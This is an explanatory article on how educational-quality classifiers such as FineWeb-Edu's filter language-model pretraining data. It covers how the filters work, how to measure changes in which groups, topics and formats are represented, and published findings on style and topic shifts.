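# Educational-quality filtering of pretraining data and its effects on which groups and topics are represented

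## What quality filtering is and how a change in representation is measured

Quality filtering is the step in preparing a language model's training data where developers decide which documents to keep. A language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible next word is, given the preceding text (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, *Language Models*, 2023). Developers first train the model on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text, adjusting it until it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) as well as it can. A model does best on text that resembles its corpus, so the choice of documents affects which subjects and kinds of language it handles well.

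Most developers who publish their recipes take much of this text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. The nonprofit behind it has collected pages since 2008 and releases a new crawl about once a month. The October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. The August crawl included pages from 33.1 million registered domains, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Filtered text from the archive supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT.

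Raw web text is poor training material because much of it consists of menus, error messages, spam and copies of other pages. In the Pile, an early open corpus, the most common sequences of 13 tokens were repeated characters, including a string of dashes that appeared 11 million times. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, give this as a typical reason to filter. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, trained small models that differed only in their data and found that those trained on filtered text scored higher on standard benchmarks. They also point out that a severe filter leaves too little text to train on.

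### The families of filter

Albalak and colleagues describe any quality filter as a function that scores each document and a mechanism that uses the score, usually with a threshold, to decide whether to keep the document. The types of filter differ mainly in how they compute the score.

Simple rules filter text by surface features such as length and punctuation. For the C4 corpus, Google removed lines without closing punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. For MassiveText, DeepMind removed documents with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words. Such rules take little computation but are imprecise. When Penedo and colleagues tried C4's rules on a 2019 crawl, the punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of the tokens. One rule for filtering computer code discards files whose lines are all nearly the same length, and on ordinary text it would probably discard a good deal of poetry.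 Developers usually filter by language at this stage too, using a small classifier that estimates the probability that a page is in English. They have set the cut-off anywhere from 0.5 to 0.99. A high cut-off removes more pages in dialects that the classifier recognises badly.

A reference-corpus filter scores a page by how closely it resembles texts that developers already trust. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary Common Crawl pages from a trusted set of Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended, then kept mostly pages that looked like the trusted set. A variant uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Meta's CCNet pipeline trains a small language model on Wikipedia and treats paragraphs with low perplexity as good.

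Similarity to a trusted reference set is a rough proxy for quality. The experiments in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) indicate that these classifiers help by removing bad pages, and that the pages they keep do not particularly resemble the reference set. One classifier had also learned to favour short texts, a preference that disappeared only after the researchers retrained it on good and bad examples of matching length. Other unintended features, including social ones, could affect scores in the same way.

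An educational classifier starts from a written question instead of a set of trusted texts. A large language model rates a sample of pages for their usefulness in teaching, and developers then train a small model to imitate those ratings on the rest of the corpus. The best-documented case is FineWeb-Edu, from the AI company Hugging Face, which keeps the pages of the FineWeb corpus that score at least 3 on a scale of 0 to 5. This leaves 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The rating model's own biases can pass into the score, a weakness that Albalak and colleagues point out in an earlier method that used GPT-4 as the judge.

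Harm filters, unlike quality filters, aim to remove text that developers consider toxic, hateful or sexual, using word lists, blocked web addresses or classifiers. They can therefore remove well-written text and keep worthless text. C4's makers deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities, a method that also tends to remove legal and medical pages. In one set of experiments that the survey describes, harm filtering made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising toxicity.

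"Quality" has no settled meaning in this field. A reference-corpus filter built on Wikipedia and books favors edited prose, while an educational classifier favors explanation. A frank personal diary might score poorly on both even if it is well written. Developers also combine different types of filter. The Arabic pipeline in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) includes simple rules, a general quality classifier and an educational classifier, so any of several steps could have removed a page that is missing from the final dataset.

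### Retention rate and amplification ratio

To find out what a filter did to a group, one needs four counts. Let a corpus contain N pages, of which K survive the filter, and let n of the original pages belong to the group, of which k survive. The group's retention rate is k/n, and the overall retention rate is K/N. The amplification ratio is the group's rate divided by the overall rate:

(k/n) ÷ (K/N) = (k/K) ÷ (n/N)

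The right-hand side rearranges the left to show the group's share of the corpus after filtering, k/K, divided by its share before, n/N. The group's share grew if the ratio is above 1 and shrank if it is below 1.

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 pages, a filter keeps 100,000, so the overall retention rate is 10%. One group has 20,000 of the original pages, and the filter keeps 600 of them, a rate of 3%. The ratio of the group's rate to the overall rate is 3% ÷ 10%, or 0.3. Dividing the group's share of the corpus after filtering by its share before filtering gives the same result, 0.6% ÷ 2%.

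The retention rate alone does not show whether a group's share of the data has changed. If a filter discards 97% of a group's pages and 97% of everything else, the group's share stays the same. FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens, so almost any group loses most of its text, and its share falls only if it loses a larger fraction than the rest of the data does. Because shares must add up to 100%, an increase in one group's share always means a decrease in at least one other's.

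Measured changes in representation can depend on whether text is counted in pages or tokens. If a filter favours long pages, a group that writes a few long articles and many short posts may end up with a smaller share of pages but a larger share of tokens. Page and token ratios are therefore not directly comparable.

### Text about a group, by its members, or in its language

Applying the formula requires deciding which pages belong to a group, and there are at least three reasonable criteria: the pages are about the group, its members wrote them, or they are in the group's language variety. One such variety is African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many, but not all, African Americans use. A linguist's article on AAL grammar is about the variety, but it is probably in standard academic English, and its writer need not be African American.

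Writers on filtering often don't distinguish between text from a group and text about it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite evidence that some filters disproportionately exclude "text from and about minorities". According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), quality filters often exclude both communities and topics. Both statements may well be right, but the share of text from a minority can rise while the share of text about it falls, or the reverse.

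Suppose a filter keeps 10% of a corpus that includes 2,000 pages about a small religious community. Outsiders wrote 500 of these pages as reference articles, and the filter keeps 40% of them. Members wrote the other 1,500, mostly forum posts and newsletters, and the filter keeps 4%. In total, the filter keeps 260 of the 2,000 pages, or 13%, so text about the community has an amplification ratio of 1.3 and its share of the corpus grows by 30%. Text by members, assuming they wrote nothing else in the corpus, has a ratio of 0.4, so its share falls by 60%.

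The three senses also call for different evidence. Text about a group is the easiest to find because researchers can search for words. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, for example, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited filters on Common Crawl sentences that mention a gender or a regional origin. Authorship is harder to establish because many web pages do not identify their writer, so researchers have to rely on pages where people describe themselves or on outside records. Identifying language variety usually requires another classifier, which makes its own errors. If those errors are random, they mix other people's pages into the group and pull its measured ratio towards 1, so a real effect looks smaller than it is.

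### How topic selection alone can produce a demographic skew

Even if a researcher knows who wrote each document, a sharp fall in women's share of a corpus after filtering does not prove that the filter marks down women's writing. A second set of invented numbers illustrates this.

A corpus of 1,000,000 pages is 10% science pages and 90% hobby pages. The filter keeps 40% of the science pages and 5% of the hobby pages. Women write 20% of the science pages and 60% of the hobby pages. Within each topic, the filter keeps women's and men's pages at the same rate.

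| | Pages before | By women | Pages kept | By women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 100,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| Hobbies | 900,000 | 540,000 | 45,000 | 27,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 560,000 | 85,000 | 35,000 |

Women wrote 56% of the corpus before filtering and about 41% of what remains. Their amplification ratio is about 0.74, and men's is about 1.34. These shifts come entirely from the change in topics, as science grows from 10% of the corpus to about 47%.

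In general, when a filter keeps every group's pages at the same rate within a topic, a group's ratio is the average of the topics' ratios, weighted by how much of the group's writing falls in each topic. In this example, science has a ratio of about 4.7 and hobbies about 0.59. Only one in 28 of the women's pages is about science, so their average stays close to the ratio for hobbies. A researcher who knows the topics can calculate this expected ratio and compare it with the observed one. Any gap between the two must have another cause, such as a penalty on style or dialect.

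The topic explanation does not settle whether the filter is justified, since women's writing makes up a smaller share of the filtered corpus whatever the cause. The cause does affect the remedy. In this example, retraining the classifier to ignore signs of the author's gender would not change that share, but keeping more hobby pages would. A group with an overall ratio of exactly 1 may also be losing within every topic and making up the loss through its choice of topics. These results depend on how topics are defined. Finer categories might show that the filter keeps different kinds of science page at different rates, and that women and men write different kinds.

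### The choice of baseline

An amplification ratio compares "after" with "before", and studies do not all mean the same thing by "before". Three baselines are common: the raw crawl, the crawl after rule-based cleaning, and the human population. They connect by simple multiplication, because a group's share of the final corpus divided by its share of the population equals

(crawl share ÷ population share) × (cleaned share ÷ crawl share) × (final share ÷ cleaned share)

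Only the last factor measures the effect of an educational filter. Comparing FineWeb-Edu with FineWeb, the corpus the classifier sorted, isolates that effect. Earlier steps had already removed much of the text. Basic rules left about 36 trillion tokens of English, removing duplicates within each snapshot reduced that to 20 trillion, and further rules reduced it to the 15 trillion in FineWeb.

Those earlier steps also change the makeup of the data. Penedo and colleagues at first removed duplicates across all their snapshots together. In a 2013 snapshot, the 10% of the text they kept contained more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists than the 90% they removed. Comparing FineWeb-Edu with the raw crawl would mix effects like this with those of the educational classifier.

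The raw crawl is skewed even before filtering. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's staff, who reject the idea that their archive is a copy of the web. The crawler favours domains that many others link to, directly or through a few steps, so it is less likely to include pages from digitally marginalised communities. It runs from the United States, so multilingual sites tend to serve it their English version. Facebook and the *New York Times* block the crawler.

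Many websites now block crawlers, and the rate varies by type of site. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.5% of the million most visited websites refuse Common Crawl's crawler. More than 14% of news and politics sites refused OpenAI's crawler, compared with 4% of shopping sites. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the share of tokens from outlets with a high rating for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The timing fits the spread of blocking but does not prove that blocking was the cause. Either way, the baseline changes from year to year. The same study found, however, that a recent crawl looked much like the popular web in its languages and subjects, apart from having less adult content and more German.

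The mix of languages on the popular web still differs greatly from the mix spoken by the world's population. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English accounts for 42.1% of Common Crawl's pages and 18.5% of speakers, Chinese for 5.6% and 14.3%, and Arabic for 0.7% and 4.1%. Before any quality filter runs, English's share of pages is therefore more than twice its share of speakers, and Arabic's is about a sixth. The true gaps for Chinese and Arabic may be somewhat smaller, since language detectors probably undercount text in non-Latin scripts, as *M-GATE* (2026) cautions about similar figures.

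Differences in internet access explain part of the gap. *Connecting the world and beyond*, a report by the UN telecommunications agency (ITU), states that 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries. The figures are 85% in cities and 58% in rural areas, and 77% for men and 71% for women. Writing pages that other sites link to is also much harder than using the internet.

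The population baseline suits questions about authors and language varieties, where one can at least define a proportional share. It works badly for text about a group, because there is no census figure for how much of the web ought to discuss Buddhism or adolescence. For such text, the corpus before filtering is usually the only workable comparison.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a filter seems to add or remove a skew. In the invented corpus of science and hobby pages, filtering lowered women's share from 56% to 41%, a loss of 15 percentage points relative to the unfiltered corpus. If the baseline is instead a population that is half female, women's share was six points too high before filtering and nine points too low after it. A milder filter that lowered the share to 50% would have matched the population, but the ratio of women's share after filtering to their share before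 it would still have been below 1, at about 0.89.

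## How FineWeb-Edu chooses its pages

FineWeb-Edu applies its educational classifier to text already cleaned for FineWeb. Hugging Face's developers started with 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024 and extracted each page's main text, leaving out menus. They dropped pages whose web addresses were on a list of adult sites and kept only those that a language classifier scored at least 0.65 for English. They then applied rules about length and repetition, removed duplicates, and applied most of C4's rules.

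Penedo and colleagues designed the last three rules themselves. They compared two versions of a 2013 snapshot, one of which had produced a worse model, and looked for simple page statistics that differed between them. The rules drop a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if repeated lines make up at least 10% of its characters, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. In a trial on a 2019 crawl, the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens. Song lyrics and short-lined poems would often fail the last rule, so some literary and informal writing had probably been removed before pages were judged on educational quality.

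### The rating prompt

To train a classifier, the developers needed pages with a known educational score. They drew 460,000 random pages from a single FineWeb snapshot from early 2024 and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model from Meta, rate each one from 0 to 5. Their prompt asks how useful the page would be for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels" and lists five criteria, each worth a point:

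1. The page gives some basic information on educational topics, even if it also carries advertising or other irrelevant material.
2. It covers matters relevant to education but does not fit educational standards closely. It may be superficial, disorganised or incoherent.
3. It is suitable for educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula. It is coherent, though it may be incomplete or too hard in places for grade-school pupils.
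4. It is highly useful at a level no higher than grade school and has a clear, consistent style, like a textbook chapter or a tutorial with exercises.
5. It is outstanding for teaching at that level, easy to follow and thorough, with nothing complex or non-educational in it.

The rating model then writes a justification of up to 100 words and gives the total score. The developers also tried prompting it to choose a single grade from predefined categories, but found that adding up points worked best.

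The criteria only make sense as a series of levels, and Llama presumably treated them that way. If the points were added literally, a flawless lesson would miss the second one, which a page earns by failing to fit educational standards closely.

The developers chose the school level to stop the rating model from favouring highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers. The prompt therefore allows a difficult page to earn the third point, but counts difficulty against it at the fourth and fifth. For example, a clear university lecture can earn a 3 but should not earn a 5.

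The prompt involves several value judgements. It mentions "school curricula" without naming a country, so the ratings depend on what the model learned about curricula in training. A page on repairing a tractor or preparing for a religious festival may teach its readers a lot and still fall outside any curriculum. The criteria also combine subject matter with organisation, coherence and style in a single score, so a rambling page about photosynthesis and a polished page about a celebrity could both get a 2 for different reasons.

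The choice of rating model is also a judgement. *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's web report accompanying the paper, describes trying Llama 3, two of Mistral's Mixtral models, and a jury that combined the scores of all three models. The developers found Llama 3 alone the most reliable, then treated its ratings as the correct answers for the classifier to reproduce.

### Copying the ratings onto 15 trillion tokens

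Llama-3-70B is far too expensive to run on the whole of FineWeb, so the developers trained a small model to imitate it. They used Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, an embedding model with 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An embedding model turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, e₁, e₂ and so on, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

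score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + b

The developers trained only the weights and the constant b, using 410,000 of the rated pages, and kept the embedding model frozen. They set aside the other 50,000 pages for checking. Scoring all of FineWeb then took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.

The classifier can only use features that the embedding already contains, and it can't distinguish those that matter for teaching from those that merely accompany them. If Llama rated formal pages higher and the embedding encodes formality, the classifier gives formality a positive weight. The classifier was also trained only on pages from a single 2024 crawl, but it scores pages from crawls as old as 2013.

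The embedding model takes at most 512 tokens, a little under 400 words of ordinary English, and the published code cuts off anything beyond that. A long page is therefore scored only on its opening. The filter could reject an essay that begins with a personal anecdote before explaining plate tectonics, or keep a sales page that opens with a textbook definition.

The code raises raw scores below 0 to 0, lowers those above 5 to 5, and rounds to the nearest whole number. A threshold of 3 therefore admits every page with a raw score above 2.5.

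Penedo and colleagues report that the classifier reached an F1 score of 82% at this threshold. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted pages that deserved it) and recall (the share of deserving pages that the classifier accepted) in a single figure. In Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, the technical summary that accompanies the model, the developers break down the results for 46,867 pages that played no part in training. Grouped at the threshold, the counts are:

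| | Classifier: 3 or more | Classifier: below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama: 3 or more | 2,679 | 1,660 |
| Llama: below 3 | 834 | 41,694 |

For the educational pages, these counts give a precision of 76%, a recall of 62% and an F1 of 68%. The classifier missed 38% of the pages that Llama scored at or above the threshold, and about a quarter of the pages it accepted had Llama scores below the threshold. The F1 for the pages below the threshold is 97%, which is easy to achieve when nine in ten pages are in that group. The two F1 scores average about 83%, so the published 82% seems to be an average over both groups.

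Most of these errors involve pages close to the cutoff. Llama gave a 2 to more than nine in ten of the wrongly accepted pages and a 3 to more than nine in ten of the wrongly rejected ones. Such errors may hardly matter for training a model, but they could affect representation, because a small advantage in style or format is enough to get a borderline page accepted.

Of the 3,513 pages that the classifier accepted, 86% scored exactly 3, the lowest passing grade, and only three scored 5. FineWeb-Edu therefore consists mostly of coherent pages that introduce some school subject, often incompletely. The more demanding fourth and fifth criteria have little effect on which pages get in.

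### Why the threshold is 3

To choose the threshold, the developers filtered the corpus at several thresholds, trained a small model on each version and compared the models on a set of benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks test the kind of knowledge schools teach. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and ARC has science questions from school tests. Other benchmarks, such as HellaSwag and PIQA, test common sense about everyday scenes and physical objects.

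Thresholds above 3 improved results on knowledge and reasoning but clearly worsened them on HellaSwag and PIQA. A threshold of 3 gave the best average. The runs were short, at 28 billion tokens according to the paper and 8 billion from a single snapshot according to the web report.

Penedo and colleagues then compared FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu in longer runs, training a 1.71-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens from each. Using FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57%. Guessing would get about 25% on four-option questions, so the MMLU margin over chance rose from 8 points to 12. The model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a level that took about 300 billion tokens of Matrix, the next best open corpus on that test. Hugging Face noticed a slight decline on HellaSwag.

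The large gain on ARC is unsurprising because the prompt favors pages suited to grade-school teaching, and ARC consists of grade-school science questions, so the filter selects material that the test covers. The gain is good evidence that school-like text prepares a model for school-like tests, but much weaker evidence that the discarded text was worse in general. The losses on HellaSwag and PIQA at higher thresholds suggest that some of that text was useful for other things.

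The best threshold also depends on which benchmarks are averaged. A developer who cared more about everyday common sense might have chosen a threshold of 2. Hugging Face also released a version with that threshold because it performed well and kept more data. That version holds 5.4 trillion tokens, or 36% of FineWeb, compared with 9% at a threshold of 3.

A threshold of 3 allows much larger increases in a group's share of the data than a threshold of 2, though such increases may not occur. No group's retention rate can exceed 100%, so a group's amplification ratio (its share after filtering divided by its share before) cannot exceed 1 divided by the overall retention rate. Measured in tokens, a group's share can grow at most 2.8-fold at a threshold of 2 and 11.5-fold at a threshold of 3.

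### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

The prompt describes what the score is meant to reward. Changing a single property of a page and scoring it again can show whether the score actually depends on that property. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested style this way in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*. They had another large language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles. They instructed it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of each page's original length.

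They then scored both versions with three educational classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's own and two from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The NVIDIA classifiers use the same embedding model as FineWeb-Edu's and were trained on the same sample of pages, as NVIDIA's *stages.text.classifiers.fineweb_edu* documents, but the ratings of those pages came from Mixtral 8x22B and Nemotron-4-340B instead of Llama.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that newly reach 3 |
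|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

For the last column, the paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but its results section gives 6% and attributes the figure of over 7% to the classifier with Mixtral ratings. The 6% is probably right, since it appears in a direct comparison of the three classifiers. At a stricter threshold of 4, FineWeb-Edu's classifier still let through about 1% of the rewritten pages, the worst result of the three.

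Hugging Face reports that the threshold of 3 removes 92% of FineWeb, so the filter would keep roughly 8,000 of 100,000 random pages. Rewriting alone would add about 6,000 more, or 6% of the total, which is a lot for a filter this severe. Some pages may have dropped below the threshold after rewriting, which would make the net gain smaller.

Three of the paper's examples suggest what changes a page's score. A lesson plan on binary code was already the kind of text the classifier scores highly, and rewriting it barely changed its score, from 4.17 to 4.15. A customer's enthusiastic note about a chocolate-flavoured tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76 after the rewrite added a heading and replaced the first-person opening with "A user recently prepared a cup of tea". The new score rounds to 3, so the classifier would now accept the tea review as educational text. A blogger's haiku with an invitation to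 reply in kind rose from just below 0 to 1.79 after the rewrite removed its "lol" and smiley and put the blogger in the third person.

The rewriting changed some of the content. In the tea review, the customer used less than a heaping teaspoon, which the rewritten version changed to a level one. The lesson plan gained a closing sentence that recommends it to educators. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz accept that automatic rewriting introduces such noise and treat their figures as approximate.

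The prompt lists order and clarity as grounds for credit, so if rewriting makes a muddled page easier to follow, a somewhat higher score is what the developers asked for. That could account for a good part of the average rise of 0.3. It is a less convincing explanation for the tea review, which gained more than two points without becoming any more useful in a classroom.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment shows one way a social skew could arise. A page written in an impersonal, encyclopaedic style is more likely to pass the filter than a conversational page on the same subject. If social groups differ in how often they use each style, the filter will keep their pages at different rates even within a topic. The experiment does not measure any such skew, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not record who wrote the pages.

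### Subject domains and human ratings

The score depends on a page's subject as well as its style. In a second experiment, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subject domains with an NVIDIA classifier and sampled 20,000 pages from each, so that a domain's frequency on the web would not affect the comparison. Science scored among the highest, as expected of a filter for educational text. Scores differed enough between domains that a threshold of 3 or 4 clearly over-represents some of them, which fits the shift in topics that Penedo and colleagues found in the finished corpus.

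Rewriting raised the average score in all 26 domains. In books and literature, nearly three quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the median original page.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked whether the problem came from the small classifier or the large model it imitates. Master's students from a language-processing course rated 100 pages using the same prompt, with three students rating each page. Their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a slightly later model than the one used for FineWeb-Edu. The researchers conclude that much of the problem starts with the large model's ratings, which may be too high.

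The 0.77 figure is hard to generalise because of how the 100 pages were chosen. They came from the pages whose classifier scores had changed most under rewriting, which are by design the cases where the score is least trustworthy, and were sampled evenly across the large model's scores. High scores are rare on the web. In Hugging Face's test sample, Llama's average rating was about 1.3 and only one page in 375 got a 5, whereas an even spread from 0 to 5 averages 2.5. Some of the high ratings in such a sample will be too high by chance, and a second rater will tend to rate those pages lower, even if the two raters are equally strict overall. This effect probably accounts for part of the 0.77.

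Scoring pages too high would not in itself distort the corpus much either. If Llama rated every page 0.77 too high, correcting the scores would have the same effect as raising the threshold, and the ranking of pages would not change. The corpus would be skewed only if Llama overrated some kinds of page more than others. A hundred pages are too few to test that for any social group.

### Finding good text or discarding bad text

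How much these preferences matter depends partly on whether a quality classifier mainly removes spam and gibberish. If it does, it should remove little of any group's real writing. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports relevant experiments, but on reference-corpus filters, which compare pages with a trusted set of texts.

An ideal classifier of this kind ranks a page by how common such pages are in the trusted set divided by how common they are on the web. Being rare on the web therefore raises a page's rank as much as being common in the trusted set. Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of the trusted set and 1% of the web, for a ratio of 2, while another makes up 0.5% of the trusted set and 0.05% of the web, for a ratio of 10. The classifier ranks the second kind higher, although it is only a quarter as common in the trusted set.

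The researchers trained models of 350 million parameters on progressively smaller top-ranked portions of a large web corpus, using several different trusted sets. Stricter selection generally improved results on the easier ARC questions. But with most trusted sets, selection beyond some point made the models worse at predicting the trusted texts themselves. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted those texts worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages.

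To see why, the researchers divided one trusted set into ten parts by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, the models steadily improved on the highest-scoring part and became much worse on the lowest-scoring one. Even within the trusted set, the filter had in effect favoured the texts least like the ordinary web, and that preference happened to suit the benchmarks.

The researchers recommend such filters for removing bad data at scale, and advise against using them to select a small "golden" subset. In their own results, however, benchmark scores often kept rising long after the filters had removed any plausible amount of spam, which suggests that the filters were also selecting for the subjects in the tests.

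Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. Clean text is easier to learn from, so if one set of texts is simply cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean set should often outperform one trained on the messy set, even on messy text. This largely held when the researchers made text messier by scrambling the order of its tokens, but not for the bands of pages that the quality classifier had graded as better and worse. The researchers take this as a sign that the classifier's scores reflect something closer to similarity in style or subject than to cleanliness.

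One classifier preferred short texts, which shows how a classifier can learn an irrelevant feature. Its trusted set was OpenOrca, a collection of questions with answers from GPT models. These texts are shorter than typical web pages, so length was an easy way to tell the two apart. A classifier with a different trusted set, KnowledgePile, showed no such preference, so the bias came from pairing OpenOrca with web pages.

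The argument about ratios does not apply directly to FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which has no trusted set. But it is also a linear model on top of fixed embeddings, so anything that regularly accompanied a high rating from Llama could have gained weight in the same way that length did. For example, Hugging Face warns that at higher scores the classifier may favour pages that merely look academic, and gives this as a reason for setting the threshold at 3 rather than higher.

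## Which topics and kinds of page grow or shrink

Penedo and colleagues checked whether their own filter changed the mix of topics. They ran 50,000 pages from FineWeb and 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu through a small embedding model, then reduced each embedding to two numbers so that each page became a point on a map, with similar pages close together. A clustering algorithm picked out the 100 densest groups of points in the combined samples, and Llama 3.1 70B named them. To measure how much each cluster grew or shrank, they subtracted its share of FineWeb from its share of FineWeb-Edu.

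The "Education, Learning, Teaching" and "History, Culture, Politics" clusters grew strongly, while "Business, Finance, Law", "Entertainment, Film, Theater" and "Places, Travel, Real Estate" shrank. The published chart includes only clusters whose share changed by at least half a percentage point. That is 250 pages in a sample of 50,000, usually far more than chance would produce. But percentage points don't show how much a topic grew or shrank relative to its original size. A gain of half a point doubles a topic that began at 0.5% of the corpus and barely affects one that began at 10%.

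Clusters like these also match a page's topic much better than its format. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, grouped pages by their embeddings in a similar way and compared the groups with separate labels for topic and format. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match), the groups scored about 0.46 against topic and 0.13 against format. A shift from forum threads to reference articles on the same topic could therefore barely show up on Penedo and colleagues' map.

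### Labelling pages by topic and format

Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, which gives each page one of 24 topics, such as health or religion, and one of 24 formats, such as personal blog, product page or news article. The format covers the page's style, purpose and origin. The researchers drafted the categories from existing web directories, used Llama-3.1-405B, a very large model from Meta, to sort sample pages into them, and revised the categories that caused confusion. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because the model had trouble choosing between them.

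Some category definitions affect how to read the results. A page that teaches mathematics belongs to science and technology, while "education and jobs" covers teaching, training and academic life as subjects in themselves. History includes geography and detailed descriptions of tourist destinations, so travel covers topics such as hotels and cruises. Recipes count as tutorials. A "knowledge article" is a neutrally written page from a moderated site such as Wikipedia or from another reputable source.

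The researchers then trained two small classifiers, one for topic and one for format, to imitate the large model, as Hugging Face did with educational scores. The classifiers were trained first on a million pages labeled by a smaller Llama model, then on 80,000 labeled by the large model. Each classifier reads a page's web address and up to 8,192 tokens of its text.

On test pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the small classifiers gave the same topic 93.5% of the time and the same format 91.8% of the time. The large model was less than 75% confident about the topic of one page in seven and the format of one in five, and agreement is presumably lower on those pages. Each page also gets only one topic, so a history of football has to go under either history or sports.

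### How two filters change the mix

Wettig and colleagues applied the labels to 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text after rule-based cleaning and deduplication. They scored every page with both FineWeb-Edu's classifier and a filter from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a research competition in selecting training data. The DCLM filter is a reference-corpus filter whose trusted set is mostly conversations with GPT-4, plus answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For each filter, they took the highest-scoring pages until they had about 30 billion tokens.

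The overall retention rate was thus 15%, so no amplification ratio could exceed about 6.7. The released FineWeb-Edu corpus contains 9% of a somewhat different collection, so its shifts are probably a little larger. In the table, each topic's amplification ratio is in brackets after its new share.

| Topic | Before | FineWeb-Edu's filter | DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% (3.8) | 8.4% (2.0) |
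| History | 2.3% | 9.0% (4.0) | 3.2% (1.4) |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% (2.2) | 7.6% (1.2) |
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% (1.7) | 5.7% (1.2) |
| Education and jobs | 5.5% | 8.7% (1.6) | 3.5% (0.6) |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% (1.1) | 12.4% (1.6) |
| Finance and business | 7.5% | 3.7% (0.5) | 5.9% (0.8) |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 3.0% (0.5) | 2.4% (0.4) |
| Travel | 3.3% | 1.3% (0.4) | 1.2% (0.4) |
| Social life | 4.8% | 1.3% (0.3) | 4.4% (0.9) |
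| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% (0.2) | 8.8% (1.1) |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% (0.2) | 3.8% (0.5) |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% (0.2) | 4.7% (1.5) |
| Fashion and beauty | 2.4% | 0.3% (0.1) | 0.7% (0.3) |

FineWeb-Edu's filter raises the combined share of science, health and history from 13% of the text to 39%, and lowers the combined share of entertainment, sports, social life, games and fashion from 26% to 5%. It keeps roughly 58% of science text and 2% of fashion text.

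These results match Penedo and colleagues' clusters for history, entertainment, business and travel. The education topic grows less than their clusters might suggest, probably because WebOrganizer classifies most lessons by the subject they teach. Religion's growth is harder to explain because the rating prompt doesn't mention religion, but pages that explain a scripture or doctrine may read like lessons.

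DCLM's filter has a milder effect on topics. Adding up all the gains, FineWeb-Edu's filter moves about 36 percentage points of the corpus from one topic to another, and DCLM's moves about 20. Games and entertainment even grow under DCLM's filter. The two filters differ just as much in the formats they prefer:

| Format | Before | FineWeb-Edu's filter | DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% (4.2) | 6.9% (1.9) |
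| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% (3.6) | 4.9% (1.8) |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | 13.7% (2.1) | 11.0% (1.7) |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 6.7% (1.9) | 5.1% (1.4) |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% (0.7) | 3.9% (0.4) |
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% (0.7) | 26.0% (1.1) |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% (0.5) | 12.4% (1.5) |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% (0.7) | 5.4% (2.9) |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% (0.4) | 2.8% (0.2) |
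| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% (0.1) | 1.2% (0.7) |
| Personal "about" page | 1.1% | 0.2% (0.1) | 0.4% (0.4) |

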